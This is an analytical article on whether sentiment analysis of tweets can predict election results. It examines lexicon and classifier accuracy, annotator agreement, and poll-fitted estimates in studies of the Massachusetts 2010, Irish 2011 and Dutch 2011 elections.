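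A label counts as correct if the program called a supporting tweet positive, an opposing tweet negative or a neutral tweet neutral. The published accuracy of 36.85% is the unweighted average of the five percentages in the last column. Across all the tweets, the program labelled 895 of 2,259 correctly, or 39.6%. Choosing among the three labels at random would be correct a third of the time, and labelling every tweet positive would be correct 46% of the time.

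But accuracy combines all three labels, and anyone who counts positive tweets as votes needs to know how often a tweet labelled positive supports the candidate.

1. The program labelled 899 tweets positive.
2. Of these, 240 supported Coakley and 216 supported Brown. That makes 456 supporting tweets, or 51%.
3. Another 194 opposed a candidate (22%), and 249 were neutral (28%).
4. Among all 2,259 tweets, whatever their label, 1,040 supported a candidate, or 46%.

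A tweet picked at random therefore has a 46% chance of expressing support, and one that the program labelled positive has a 51% chance. The gain is small because the program labelled other tweets positive almost as often. It gave that label to 44% of the supporting tweets, 40% of the neutral ones and 33% of the opposing ones. It also labelled more supporting tweets neutral (467) than positive (456), and the formula discards tweets labelled neutral.

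Negative labels were somewhat more informative. Of the 342 tweets labelled negative, 42% opposed a candidate, compared with 26% of all tweets. But the negative label was useless for tweets about Coakley. Excluding neutral tweets, 139 tweets about her were labelled negative, and 72 of those came from her supporters. The formula would count all 139 as votes for Brown.

The table also shows how the formula could still come so close to the result. The readers found a stance in 1,632 tweets. If each of these names the candidate it supports or opposes, the formula with the readers' labels gives Coakley (525 + 350) / 1,632, or 53.6%, and so picks the wrong winner. With the program's labels for the same tweets, it gives her (310 + 121) / 910, or 47.4%, within 0.2 points of her actual share. As in California in 2008, misreading the tweets improved the estimate because it happened to offset another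 error, which was that these Twitter users, or at least those who expressed a stance, were friendlier to Coakley than the voters were.

The comparison is limited because the hand-labelled tweets came from the least active users, who wrote only 14% of the collection. According to Mustafaraj and colleagues, such users mostly joined in once the result was known, so the 53.6% is not a pre-election estimate. The 574 accounts with at least 50 tweets each wrote nearly 30% of the collection. They used far more hashtags and retweets, and the program may have performed differently on them. Human readers also disagree. In Wilson, Wiebe and Hoffmann's *Recognizing Contextual Polarity* (2009), two people judging the polarity of opinionated phrases from news articles agreed on 82% of them. Errors of that size would make the table's figures less exact, but would hardly explain why the program called a third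 of the opposing tweets positive.

### A longer word list

In *Can Collective Sentiment Expressed on Twitter Predict Political Elections?*, Chung and Mustafaraj (2011) tested whether a bigger lexicon would help. They used 2,325 tweets chosen from the same collection in the same way, so their study is closer to a second look at the same material than to an independent test. The original lexicon covered less than 40% of their data and was 41.4% accurate. They replaced it with one derived from SentiWordNet, which scores more than 200,000 combinations of words and meanings. Coverage rose to 80%, but accuracy reached only 47.2%, barely above the 45% or so that labelling every tweet positive would have achieved.

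With the longer list, the program labelled 69% of the supporting tweets positive, up from 46%. But it also labelled 44% of the opposing tweets positive, up from just under a third. It matched more words in both groups of tweets, and many of those words were positive.

Some mistakes came from the word list itself. The program counted "I'm glad that Scott Brown won" as negative because the list classed both "glad" and "won" as negative. Another user hoped that Coakley would lose in two days, but the program recognised only "two" and "days" because it did not reduce "loses" to "lose". A better dictionary and some grammar could fix such errors.

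### Irony, news and attacks

Other mistakes would occur even with a perfect lexicon. Wilson and colleagues, who worked with the lexicon used in these studies, distinguish a word's prior polarity, which the lexicon records, from its contextual polarity, which is what the word conveys in a particular sentence. "Trust" is listed as positive, but in "National Environment Trust" it is part of a name and expresses no feeling.

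Irony reverses a word's prior polarity. One Massachusetts tweet read "How is this POSSIBLE?! Scott Brown? Really, MA? You let me down." Chung and Mustafaraj's program found "possible" and "really", both positive in its list, but did not detect the dismay. Another user was plainly miserable but used cheerful words, professing to love their Republican friends and then complaining that everyone on Facebook was uncorking champagne over Brown's win.

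News reports cause a different problem, because their tone reflects the event rather than the author's opinion. One tweet reported that law enforcement was looking into "talk of violence" against Coakley on Facebook. A program that finds "violence" next to her name labels the tweet negative, and the formula counts it as a vote for Brown, although the author expressed no view of her and many readers would have sympathised with her. Similarly, when a candidate wins a debate or an endorsement, tweets that only pass on the headline are labelled positive and counted as votes for that candidate. An event can also be good news for one side and bad news for the other, as in Wilson and colleagues' example of a report that Israel failed to defeat Hezbollah.

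A sentiment lexicon can mislabel attacks in two ways. First, an attack may contain no hostile word. One retweeted user was "thinking of all the Catholics" providing emergency care in Haiti and "wondering what Coakley thinks about that". Anyone who had followed the campaign would recognise the accusation that she was hostile to Catholics, but none of these words is negative, and a lexicon may well list "care" as positive. Second, the hostile word may be aimed at somebody other than the candidate named, as in "A gop in Teddy's seat would be a travesty. Vote COAKLEY". The tweet attacks the Republicans (the GOP) but names only Coakley, so if "travesty" is in the lexicon, an open appeal to vote for her is counted as a vote for Brown. Tweets like this may account for some of the 72 tweets that supported Coakley but were labelled negative.

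Language models now handle many of these cases much better, since they interpret whole sentences. In *PolitiSky24*, Rostami, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2025) used the model DeepSeek-V3 to judge where users of the network Bluesky stood on Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, based on up to ten relevant posts per user and candidate. It matched the experts' labels in 81% of cases. Its most common confusion was of a kind already seen in 2010. Of the users who, according to the experts, neither supported nor opposed a candidate, it classified 19% as supporters, typically because they had shared favourable news or quoted the candidate. Sarcasm also caused errors. Posts often don't contain the evidence needed to interpret them. In *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse*, Sucu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models did much better on posts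 from a political forum, with up to 74% accuracy, when they also received a summary of what the author had written before.

Rostami and colleagues also found a user who wrote "I will vote for Harris. I hate Harris", and explained that her government would be easier to deal with than Trump's. The experts labelled the user's stance "neither", while the model's label was "favour". The model's label was wrong under the experts' guidelines, but it is the useful one for counting votes.

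### A smear campaign counted as praise

Metaxas and colleagues then tested the program on tweets whose purpose was not in doubt. According to *The Fake News Spreading Plague* (Mustafaraj and Metaxas, 2017), somebody created nine Twitter accounts within 15 minutes on 15 January 2010, four days before the vote. The accounts had names such as "CoakleyAgainstU", and in 138 minutes they sent 929 tweets to 573 users, nearly all of whom had just been tweeting about the election. Every tweet linked to a website that used extracts from a speech out of context to claim falsely that Coakley opposed employing Catholics in emergency rooms.

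The test covered 925 of the smear tweets. The program labelled 344 of them negative, 212 neutral and 369 positive. The negative share was higher than in the hand-labelled sample (37% against 15%), so the lexicon did detect some of the hostility. But the positive share, 40%, was the same as among ordinary tweets about the election. The formula, applied to these tweets alone, would give 369 votes to Coakley, the target of the smears, and 344 to Brown, putting her at 51.8%. Counting mentions would credit her with all 925 tweets.

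The smears had a negligible effect on the estimate in this election, since they made up about 1% of the tweets that named one candidate in the days before the vote. They are a more serious problem for the argument that errors cancel out, because the nine accounts repeated more or less the same message. If the program misclassified one version, it would misclassify every copy. Twitter soon suspended the accounts, but 143 of the recipients had already retweeted the message. Removing fake accounts from the data would leave these retweets by real people in place.

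### Inferred votes and the politicians people follow

The hand-labelled tweets showed that the program classified individual messages poorly. A user's tweets taken together might still reveal a preference, and Metaxas and colleagues looked for that preference using an independent measure of political leaning. Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal organisation, scores members of Congress on their voting records, from 0 for the most conservative to 100 for the most liberal. The researchers gave each Twitter user the average score of the members that user followed. About 14,000 of these users had also tweeted about the Massachusetts election.

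For each user, the researchers added up the polarity of the tweets about each candidate and subtracted Coakley's total from Brown's. A high result meant an inferred preference for Brown, so it should go with a low score for political leaning, which indicated a conservative. The correlation was in the expected direction but weak, at −0.18. Its square shows that differences in leaning accounted for about 3% of the variation in inferred preference. The correlation was −0.15 for opinions of Brown alone and 0.09 for opinions of Coakley, both in the expected direction.

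Some of this weakness may come from how leaning was measured. People follow politicians they oppose, journalists follow both sides, and an average over one or two accounts is a crude guide to anybody's politics. The program also had little text to analyse for users who posted only a tweet or two. The correlation shows that this lexicon recovered very little that agreed with the politicians users chose to follow, but their tweets may still have contained more signs of their preferences.

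## Ireland 2011: counting only the positive tweets

In Massachusetts, a tweet that the lexicon labelled positive was barely more likely than any other to support a candidate. Bermingham and Smeaton (2011), two computer scientists at Dublin City University, instead used a classifier trained on tweets that people had labelled by their attitude to a particular party. *On Using Twitter to Monitor Political Sentiment and Predict Election Results* compares the positive-tweet rule with a mention count on the same data.

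The Irish general election of 25 February 2011 followed a banking collapse and an international bailout. Fianna Fáil, in government since 1997, fell from about 42% of first-preference votes to 17.4%. Fine Gael came first with 36.1%, ahead of Labour (19.4%), Sinn Féin (9.9%) and the Greens (1.8%), who had governed with Fianna Fáil. Bermingham and Smeaton collected 32,578 tweets about these five parties between 8 and 25 February. They left out independents and smaller parties, which took 15% of the vote, and removed tweets that reported poll results.

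The same system ran a public "Twitter Tracker" on the news site TheJournal.ie, which Silicon Republic's *Researcher analyses election 'sentiment' twitter trends* (2011) described two days before the vote. The tracker showed the volume and tone of tweets about each party but did not project vote shares, so the estimates below are not forecasts.

### Labelling the tweets

Nine annotators labelled tweets on two days, a week apart, before 8 February. They judged each tweet separately for each party, so one tweet could be positive about Labour and negative about Fine Gael. They were told to label opinions, emotions, evaluations and speculation about the party, and to ignore news that was merely good or bad for it. This made their labels closer to stance than a lexicon's.

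Of the 7,203 pairs, 884 were positive (12%), 2,537 negative (35%), 3,629 neutral (50%) and 153 mixed. The positive share was 9% on the first day and 14% on the second.

Two annotators labelled a small part of the material (3.5%) independently, and Bermingham and Smeaton measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it:

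α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The Irish annotators reached 0.478. If the doubly labelled pairs had the same mix of labels as the rest, two people labelling at random in those proportions would disagree on about 61% of them, and the annotators' alpha would mean they disagreed on about 32%. Many researchers distrust labels with an alpha below 0.67.

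The election annotators may have disagreed partly because the tweets were about politics. In his doctoral thesis, *Sentiment Analysis and Real-time Microblog Search*, Bermingham (2011) reports an alpha of 0.78 for tweets about the television contest *The X Factor*, of which 31% were positive. But the two people who labelled those tweets already knew sentiment analysis, unlike the election annotators.

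### A classifier that missed two thirds of the praise

The researchers removed party names, usernames and links from the tweets so that the classifier could not learn which parties were unpopular, then trained it on single words. Their first version, which used a standard method called naive Bayes, recognised only 6 of the 884 positive pairs. When positive examples are so rare, a classifier can be right most of the time while labelling almost nothing positive. The researchers therefore added boosting, which trains a series of classifiers and gives more weight each time to the examples that earlier ones got wrong.

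The boosted version was 65.1% accurate on labelled tweets held back from training, compared with 50.2% for calling everything neutral. Bermingham's thesis, which counts slightly more negative pairs than the paper, breaks the results down:

| Label given by people | Program: positive | Program: negative | Program: neutral | Total | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 295 | 243 | 346 | 884 | 33.4 |
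| Negative | 59 | 1,872 | 785 | 2,716 | 68.9 |
| Neutral | 154 | 936 | 2,538 | 3,628 | 70.0 |
| Total | 508 | 3,051 | 3,669 | 7,228 | |

When the program called a pair positive, it was right 58% of the time (295 of 508). Only 12% of all pairs were positive, so this is nearly five times better than picking at random. The program's positive labels were also far more informative than the Massachusetts lexicon's. The published tables combine the parties, so we can't tell from them whether the program missed the same proportion of praise for each party.

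The program may not have treated all the parties alike. Bermingham and Smeaton listed the words most typical of the tweets it had labelled positive or negative for each party. For positive tweets about Fianna Fáil, the top three words were "lesson", "unparalleled" and "failure", probably because the program had mistaken a much-copied criticism for praise.

### Four measures

Besides the mention count and the positive-tweet rule, Bermingham and Smeaton calculated each party's share of all negative tweets. Their fourth measure compares praise and criticism within one party:

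log ratio = log₁₀ ((positive tweets + 1) / (negative tweets + 1))

Adding 1 avoids division by zero. The ratio is 0 when praise and criticism are equal, and −1 when there is about ten times as much criticism. An invented example with three parties shows how the measures differ:

| Party | Mentions | Positive | Negative | Share of mentions (%) | Share of positive (%) | Share of negative (%) | Log ratio |
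|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 49 | 299 | 50 | 41 | 55 | −0.78 |
| B | 300 | 59 | 119 | 30 | 49 | 22 | −0.30 |
| C | 200 | 12 | 129 | 20 | 10 | 24 | −1.00 |

Party B wins under the positive-tweet rule even though it gets twice as much criticism as praise. The log ratio does not give a vote share, because a small party and a large one can have the same ratio.

For most of the Irish campaign the log ratio differed little between parties, and there were about six negative tweets for every positive one. Shortly before election day the tone of tweets about the parties began to diverge, and it became positive overall for Labour and Sinn Féin, which both won record numbers of seats. Bermingham and Smeaton thought this might hint at the outcome. But Fine Gael also won a record number of seats, and Bermingham and Smeaton report no such turn in its favour.

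### Praise against mentions

The next table gives the MAE against the election result, in percentage points. Each party's result is its share of the combined vote for these five parties, so Fine Gael has 42.7% and the Greens have 2.1%.

| Tweets used | Mentions | Positive tweets | Negative tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from 8 February | 5.58 | 5.76 | 6.58 |
| Last day | 8.41 | 5.74 | 12.48 |
| Last 3 days | 9.20 | 8.05 | 12.03 |
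| Last 7 days | 7.90 | 7.18 | 9.82 |
| Last 1,000 tweets | 8.05 | 8.57 | 10.88 |
| Last 2,000 tweets | 7.95 | 6.63 | 13.35 |
| Last 5,000 tweets | 7.23 | 7.01 | 10.66 |
| Last 10,000 tweets | 9.26 | 8.08 | 12.06 |
| Hand-labelled, before 8 February | 9.68 | 10.37 | 11.28 |

Counting positive tweets was more accurate than counting mentions in six of the nine samples, though the samples overlap and all come from one election. Counting mentions was slightly more accurate when the researchers used every tweet from the campaign. Nine opinion polls taken during the campaign had an average error of 1.61 points, and the exit poll had an error of 1.08.

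Using all the tweets, counting each negative tweet as a vote for the party it criticised would have been only 0.8 points less accurate than counting the positive ones. Large parties attract more tweets of every kind, so a party's share of the negative tweets partly reflects its size. Some of the accuracy of counting positive tweets must also come from party size.

The small samples also contained very few positive tweets. If the program labelled tweets positive as often as it had in testing, the last 1,000 tweets would have included about 70 positive ones. A party's 30% share of those would have a margin of error of roughly 11 points, even if the 70 were a random sample of all positive tweets. Bermingham and Smeaton found that the error of this estimate varied wildly during the campaign.

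The researchers' methods overestimated the vote for the Greens and underestimated the vote for Fianna Fáil. They suspected that Green supporters were unusually active online, and noticed that many tweets about the Greens were comments on how little support the party had. Fianna Fáil attracted few tweets and plenty of criticism. But it had traditionally been the largest party, and the researchers suggested that many people still voted for it out of loyalty.

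### Why the hand-labelled tweets did worse

Counting only positive tweets gave an error of 10.37 points on the hand-labelled tweets, where it should have worked best because people had read every one. Giving each of the five parties 20% of the vote gives about the same error (10.5 points).

Most of the error on the annotators' tweets probably came from the sample, so it does not show that accurate labels make the estimate worse. The mention count, which ignores the labels, also had a large error on these tweets (9.68 points, against 5.58 for the campaign). Bermingham and Smeaton pointed to the gap in time before the election, but that can explain only part of the error, because the polls published between 30 January and 6 February were all within four points of the final result by the same measure. The annotators' tweets also came from just two labelling sessions, and the researchers had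 chosen them for variety, to train a program, rather than to represent the campaign.

Within this sample, positive tweets still did slightly worse than mentions. This is weak evidence against the rule itself, since the program's mistakes can't explain the result. A fairer test would have people label a random sample of tweets from the last days of the campaign and compare the positive shares from their labels with the program's for the same tweets.

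### Fitting the tweets to the polls

Bermingham and Smeaton also combined all four measures in a linear regression, a method that finds the weights that bring an equation closest to a set of known values. Here the known values were poll results. With shares written as fractions and all tweets since 8 February, the equation was:

estimated share = 1.34 × mentions + 0.65 × positive − 1.00 × negative + 0.22 × log ratio + 0.18

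The signs look sensible, since praise raises the estimate and criticism lowers it. The error was 3.67 points, compared with 5.51 for an equation using mentions alone. The researchers concluded that sentiment slightly improved on volume. Without the log ratio, the error was only slightly higher, at 3.83 points.

However, 3.67 is the error against the same polls the researchers used to set the weights. Adding measures nearly always improves such a fit, even if they are useless for prediction. This equation had five adjustable numbers for five parties whose poll ratings moved only modestly during the campaign. If nothing had moved, five numbers could have matched the five parties exactly.

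Against the election result, the error rose to 5.85 points, slightly worse than counting mentions. In his meta-analysis, Gayo-Avello mistakenly lists 3.67 as the error against the result, which makes the method look better than it was. His main objection holds either way. In his survey, he doubted the value of a method that is trained on polls and then predicts less accurately than they do. A Dutch study of another 2011 election also used polls to correct its tweet data.

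### When nearly all the talk is negative

Counting only positive tweets discards most of what people write, and the classifier's mistakes matter more when positive tweets are rare. The Irish classifier found 33.4% of the positive pairs and wrongly labelled 3.4% of the others positive. At those rates, if only 30 of 1,000 tweets were positive, it would find about 10 of them and add about 33 neutral or negative ones, so about three quarters of the inferred votes would come from mislabelled tweets. Parties that people discuss more would collect more of these false votes, and the count of positive tweets would start to resemble a count of mentions.

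Counting only positive tweets can mislead when very few tweets are positive, as happened in Portugal. *Sentiment Aggregate Functions for Political Opinion Polling using Microblog Streams* (Saleiro, Gomes and Soares, 2016) analysed 232,979 mentions of five party leaders between 2011 and 2013, when the country was also under a bailout. The paper's program labelled only 782 of them (0.3%) positive, and 306 of those were about the leader of the Left Bloc, a small left-wing party. Counting only positive tweets would have given the party 39% of the vote, while polls had it between 5% and 15%. The prime minister's party, which always polled above 23%, would have received 15%.

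The Portuguese tweets may not have been quite as negative as the classifier found. Saleiro and colleagues report an accuracy of over 80%, but a classifier can reach that while missing nearly all the positive tweets, as naive Bayes did in Ireland. They did not use the rule to estimate votes. They fed the Irish measures and many others into models that predicted the monthly polls. The better model had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 0.61 for repeating the previous month's poll.

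In some elections, positive tweets are not scarce. In *Inferring Political Preferences from Twitter* (2020), a study of that year's Delhi election, 17% of the labelled tweets supported one party and 14% opposed it. But having more positive tweets does not necessarily make the rule work. In *A Bi-level assessment of Twitter in predicting the results of an election* (2022), which covers the same election, the winning party did not lead on positive sentiment in any period examined.

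When ordinary users mostly complain, politicians and activists may write much of the praise. *Negativity Spreads Faster* (2022) examined tweets by members of parliament and found that almost half of the labelled British ones were positive, though negative tweets were the largest group in Spain and Greece. In the Irish data, the words typical of positive tweets about the Greens included "flyer", "candidate", "welcomes" and "preference", which sound more like campaign publicity than voters' opinions.

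### A second Irish classifier

In *Sentiment Analysis of Political Tweets*, Bakliwal, Foster and colleagues (2013) tried to classify the sentiment of tweets about the same election more accurately, but did not estimate votes. They collected 7,916 tweets between 20 and 25 January 2011, of which 4,710 were retweets or duplicates. Two Irish annotators labelled the rest by attitude to a party or its leader, and a third person settled disagreements. Excluding sarcastic, mixed and irrelevant tweets left 2,624, of which just under 10% were positive.

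Adding up word scores from a lexicon gave an accuracy of 52.4%, below the 54.0% from calling every tweet neutral. The researchers then counted only adjectives, reversed the score after words such as "not", added political phrases and gave more weight to words near the party's name. They also wrote a rule for comparisons so that "Fast Food sounds like a better vote than Fianna Fail" would count against Fianna Fail. Together these changes raised accuracy to 59.0%, though the political phrases came from the same tweets used for testing. A trained classifier that combined lexicon scores with the 1,000 most informative words reached 61.6%, their best result.

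Some of the improvements caused new mistakes. For example, the program treated "vote" followed by a party's name as support, so it gave a positive label to a tweet warning that a vote for Sinn Féin would lead to job losses.

Sarcastic tweets were much harder to classify. In one, a user promised to vote for Fine Gael if the party dressed one of its politicians as a leprechaun and sent him to the White House. The best lexicon method classified only 87 of the 344 correctly (25%), which is worse than choosing among three labels at random. Including sarcastic tweets would have lowered its overall accuracy from 59% to 55%.

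## Netherlands 2011: counting every tweet that is not negative

In *Predicting the 2011 Dutch Senate Election Results with Twitter*, Tjong Kim Sang and Bos (2012), computational linguists at the University of Groningen, removed only the tweets that were negative about a party and counted the rest as votes for it. They kept many more tweets than Bermingham and Smeaton, whose rule of counting only positive tweets discarded most of the Irish ones.

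Dutch voters choose their Senate indirectly. On 2 March 2011 they elected 566 members of provincial councils, who elected the 75 senators on 23 May. Pollsters translate voting intentions for the provincial election into Senate seats, and the Groningen researchers did the same with tweets. They measured their error in seats:

error = Σ |estimated seats − actual seats|

A misplaced seat counts twice, once for the party that wrongly gets it and once for the party that should have had it. An error of 18 therefore means nine misplaced seats. While developing the method, the researchers used the average of two opinion polls in place of the actual seats.

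### Mentions, single-party tweets and single users

They began with one day, Wednesday 16 February, two weeks before the provincial vote. Their collection held about 1.7 million tweets from that day, of which about 7,000 named a party. They searched for 11 national parties and removed false matches for the ChristenUnie, whose abbreviation "CU" is also slang for "see you". An alliance of regional parties, the OSF, appeared too rarely to count, so they gave it the one seat it had won in each of the two previous elections and used the tweets to allocate the other 74.

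Counting every mention gave an error of 21 seats compared with the polls. The largest gap was for the PVV, Geert Wilders's anti-Islam party, which had 18 seats by this count and 12 in the polls. Labour (PvdA) had 9 seats instead of 13.

The researchers then tried to make the count more like an election. Some users had tweeted about parties dozens of times that day, the busiest 59 times. Other tweets named several parties without favouring any. In their workshop slides, Tjong Kim Sang and Bos quote a user who listed nine parties and asked which Rotterdam pub would be showing the debate to their supporters. The table shows the results when they removed such tweets, kept only each user's first tweet, or did both. The last column, calculated from their seat numbers, compares the same estimates with the Senate elected in May.

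| Tweets counted (16 February) | PVV seats | PvdA seats | Error against polls | Error against result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every mention | 18 | 9 | 21 | 20 |
| Only tweets naming one party | 22 | 8 | 29 | 28 |
| Only each user's first tweet | 17 | 8 | 22 | 20 |
| Both restrictions | 19 | 8 | 25 | 24 |
| Both, with sentiment weights | 13 | 7 | 23 | 22 |
| Average of two polls | 12 | 13 | | |
| Senate elected in May | 10 | 14 | | |

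None of the restrictions reduced the error. Dropping tweets that named several parties increased it the most, and half of that increase came from the PVV, which people evidently mentioned on its own more often than they did other parties. Tweets that named several parties had spread the mentions more evenly across parties.

This was not a quirk of one Wednesday. Sanders and van den Bosch (2020), in *Optimising Twitter-based Political Election Prediction with Relevance and Sentiment Filters*, had volunteers label 5,375 tweets from the ten days up to the same election. Mentions in all of these tweets gave an MAE of 2.65 points. Tweets naming one party gave 3.23, and tweets naming several gave 1.99. The tweets that reveal least about their authors' votes produced the best estimate, which is hard to square with the idea that the count works by detecting votes. (The same thing happened in the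 2012 parliamentary election, but not in the provincial elections of 2015.)

The Groningen researchers still thought, reasonably, that the restrictions were a good idea. A rule that gives one person 59 votes is indefensible even if its results are closer to the polls. But keeping only a user's first tweet of the day is also arbitrary, and no such rule can identify which party someone would vote for if they write about several.

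### Sentiment weights

The two researchers had no reliable sentiment program for Dutch, so they labelled 1,678 political tweets themselves. Each independently judged whether a tweet was negative or non-negative towards the party it named. One user, for example, regretted that the right-wing liberal VVD was going to ban Sunday shopping and gave it a "#fail".

The two annotators agreed on 1,333 tweets, or 79.4%, and reported a kappa of 0.59. Kappa, like the alpha used in Ireland, corrects agreement for chance. Their figures imply a chance agreement of about 50%, since (0.794 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.59. Their agreement was therefore 59% of the way from chance to perfect, which is moderate for a choice between only two labels. They set aside the 345 disputed tweets, which one annotator had labelled negative and the other had not.

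After removing tweets that named several parties and repeated tweets by the same user, they had 534 non-negative and 227 negative tweets. Each party's weight was its non-negative share. The VVD had 89 non-negative tweets and 42 negative ones:

weight of VVD = 89 / (42 + 89) = 0.68

They multiplied each party's tweet count by its weight. The PVV had 811 tweets and a weight of 0.49, which left 397. The progressive liberals of D66 had 207 tweets and a weight of 0.94, which left 195. Before weighting, the PVV had almost four times as many tweets as D66, and afterwards it had about twice as many.

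The weights reduced the total error against the polls from 25 seats to 23. They cut the PVV's error from seven seats to one, but the seats it lost went to other parties. Two went to GroenLinks, the green party, which now had nine seats compared with four in the polls. Labour's estimate was already far too low, and it fell by another seat because people complained about Labour as well. The total error for parties other than the PVV grew by four seats.

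Some of the weights were also uncertain. The VVD's weight was based on 131 tweets, which gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and small parties had far fewer tweets. The Party for the Animals got the maximum weight of 1.00. *Twitter in The Netherlands* (Tjong Kim Sang, 2012) gives weights from a larger set of more than 4,000 tweets, and that party's weight there is 0.85. The VVD's weight is the same in the larger set and the PVV's is 0.52, so the contrast between the large parties looks reliable.

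### What a neutral tweet reveals about a vote

A non-negative tweet can express strong support for a party or just link to a debate schedule. The Groningen labels do not distinguish between the two, but those collected by Sanders and van den Bosch do. At least three people judged each tweet, and the majority judgment became its label. The table covers tweets from 2011 that named a single party. Its last two columns are based on the assumption that no tweet was both positive and negative.

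| Party | Groningen weight | Positive (%) | Negative (%) | Neither (%) | Positive share of non-negative tweets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVV | 0.49 | 5.0 | 48.0 | 47.0 | 10 |
| VVD | 0.68 | 19.9 | 23.1 | 57.0 | 26 |
| CDA (Christian Democrats) | 0.70 | 17.1 | 31.3 | 51.6 | 25 |
| PvdA | 0.69 | 21.4 | 27.8 | 50.8 | 30 |
| SP (Socialists) | 0.90 | 17.3 | 19.9 | 62.8 | 22 |
| D66 | 0.94 | 31.8 | 12.8 | 55.4 | 36 |
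| GroenLinks | 0.81 | 25.9 | 15.5 | 58.6 | 31 |

For every party, most of the votes inferred under the non-negative rule come from neutral tweets. Only one in ten of the PVV's inferred votes comes from a positive tweet, compared with more than one in three of D66's. A neutral tweet shows that its author was thinking about the party, perhaps because the party was in the news. Only 617 of the 5,375 tweets (11%) contained a clear statement of whom the author would vote for or had voted for.

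Neutral tweets might reflect news coverage more than voting. In *Correlating Political Party Names in Tweets, Newspapers and Election Results*, Sanders and van den Bosch (2022) compared how often tweets and newspapers named each party before five Dutch elections. The parties' shares of tweets were slightly closer to their shares of newspaper articles than to the election results, but the difference was too small to be conclusive. In four of the five elections, newspaper mentions were closer to the result than tweets were.

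Removing the negative tweets did not reliably help either. In the 2020 study, it lowered the MAE from 2.65 to 2.60 points in 2011 and from 2.57 to 2.03 in 2015, but raised it from 1.99 to 2.43 in 2012. This is possibly because big parties attract more criticism. Across the parties and elections, the percentage of negative tweets about a party correlated with its vote at 0.51, while the percentage of positive tweets had almost no correlation with it (0.07). Removing negative tweets therefore tends to lower the estimated vote of large parties. This reduces the error when a large party has too many mentions, as the PVV did in February 2011, but increases it when a large party has too few, as Labour did.

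Stricter definitions of support made the 2011 estimate worse. Positive tweets alone gave an MAE of 3.36 points. Tweets in which people stated their own vote gave 3.93, even though they require hardly any inference from tone. With 617 tweets, chance would explain only about one point of that error. The more likely cause is that people who announced their vote on Twitter voted differently from everyone else.

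### Weights taken from the polls

Tjong Kim Sang and Bos also suspected the sample. They estimated that people aged 10 to 19 made up 34% of Dutch Twitter users but 12% of the population, while people over 60 made up less than 2% of users and more than a fifth of the population. They could not tell how old individual users were, so they corrected each party's total directly, using the two polls from the week of 16 February:

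poll weight = party's share of poll seats / party's share of sentiment-weighted tweets

The polls gave the PVV 12 of the 74 seats, and it had 397 of the 2,285 weighted tweets, so its poll weight was (12/74) / (397/2,285) = 0.93. Labour's weight was 1.76 and GroenLinks's was 0.47. With these weights the error against the polls fell from 23 seats to 2, and the remaining 2 came from rounding. As with the Irish regression, the drop only shows that the researchers had fitted the tweets to the polls.

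For the final estimate, they collected 64,395 political tweets from 23 February to 1 March, the day before the provincial vote. The two restrictions left 28,704 tweets. They multiplied each party's count by the sentiment weight and the poll weight they had calculated for 16 February.

To work out the effect of this, let P be a party's share in the February polls, s its sentiment weight, and T₁ and T₂ its shares of the tweets on 16 February and in the final week. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

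estimate ∝ T₂ × s × P / (T₁ × s) = P × T₂ / T₁

The sentiment weight cancels out in the final estimate, because a party with many negative tweets gets a low sentiment weight and therefore a higher poll weight. The researchers do not mention that, apart from rounding, they would have obtained the same final estimate without reading any of the 1,678 tweets. The non-negative rule affected only the intermediate estimate that was 23 seats from the polls.

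This leaves an old poll, adjusted for changes in how much people tweeted about each party. In *Twiqs.nl*, a lecture about his Dutch tweet archive, Tjong Kim Sang (2015) describes the calculation in much the same way. If Labour polls at 12 seats when it appears in 20% of tweets, and it later appears in 25%, the estimate is 25/20 × 12 = 15 seats.

The table compares the final estimate with the last polls by two companies, Politieke Barometer and Maurice de Hond. The "equal counts" column comes from a test the researchers ran on their own method.

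| Party | Result | Tweets and February polls | Equal counts | Politieke Barometer | Maurice de Hond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VVD | 16 | 14 | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| PvdA | 14 | 16 | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| CDA | 11 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| PVV | 10 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| SP | 8 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| D66 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| GroenLinks | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| ChristenUnie | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 50Plus (pensioners) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
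| SGP (orthodox Protestants) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Party for the Animals | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| OSF | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Error (seats) | | 18 | 8 | 14 | 14 |

The final estimate was 18 seats off, compared with 14 for each pollster. The gap is arguably smaller, because a voting incident in May cost D66 a seat, which went to the SP. Without that incident, the errors would have been 16 seats for the tweets and 14 and 16 for the polls. The estimate had a mean absolute error of 1.45 points in vote share. Sanders and van den Bosch counted mentions in the last ten days without correcting them with polls, and their error was 2.71 points.

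An estimate that Tjong Kim Sang presented in January 2012, apparently with sentiment weights but no poll weights, also did worse. His slides give its error as 21 seats, but the party figures add up to 24. He also compared it with an election held among high-school pupils, where it was off by 22 seats. If the error had arisen mainly because Twitter users are young, the estimate should have matched the pupils' votes much better than the adults'.

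### The same estimate without the tweets

Tjong Kim Sang and Bos tested whether the tweet counts still mattered once they had fitted the weights to the polls. They pretended that every party appeared in the same number of tweets every day, set all sentiment weights to 1 and calculated new poll weights. The error against the election result dropped from 18 seats to 8.

With equal counts, T₂/T₁ is 1 for every party, so the formula returns P, the average of the February polls, rounded to whole seats. The difference between 8 and 18 is therefore the effect of the real tweets. They changed the predicted seats of nine parties, bringing the PVV closer to its result and increasing the error for the other eight. The error increased most for D66, whose prediction went from the correct 5 seats to 8.

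Luck made the contrast larger, because the method started from unusually good polls. Each of the two February polls was 10 seats off the eventual result, while the same companies' final polls were 14 off. With worse starting polls, the equal-counts error would have been larger too. But luck does not explain why the tweets moved the estimates for eight parties in the wrong direction.

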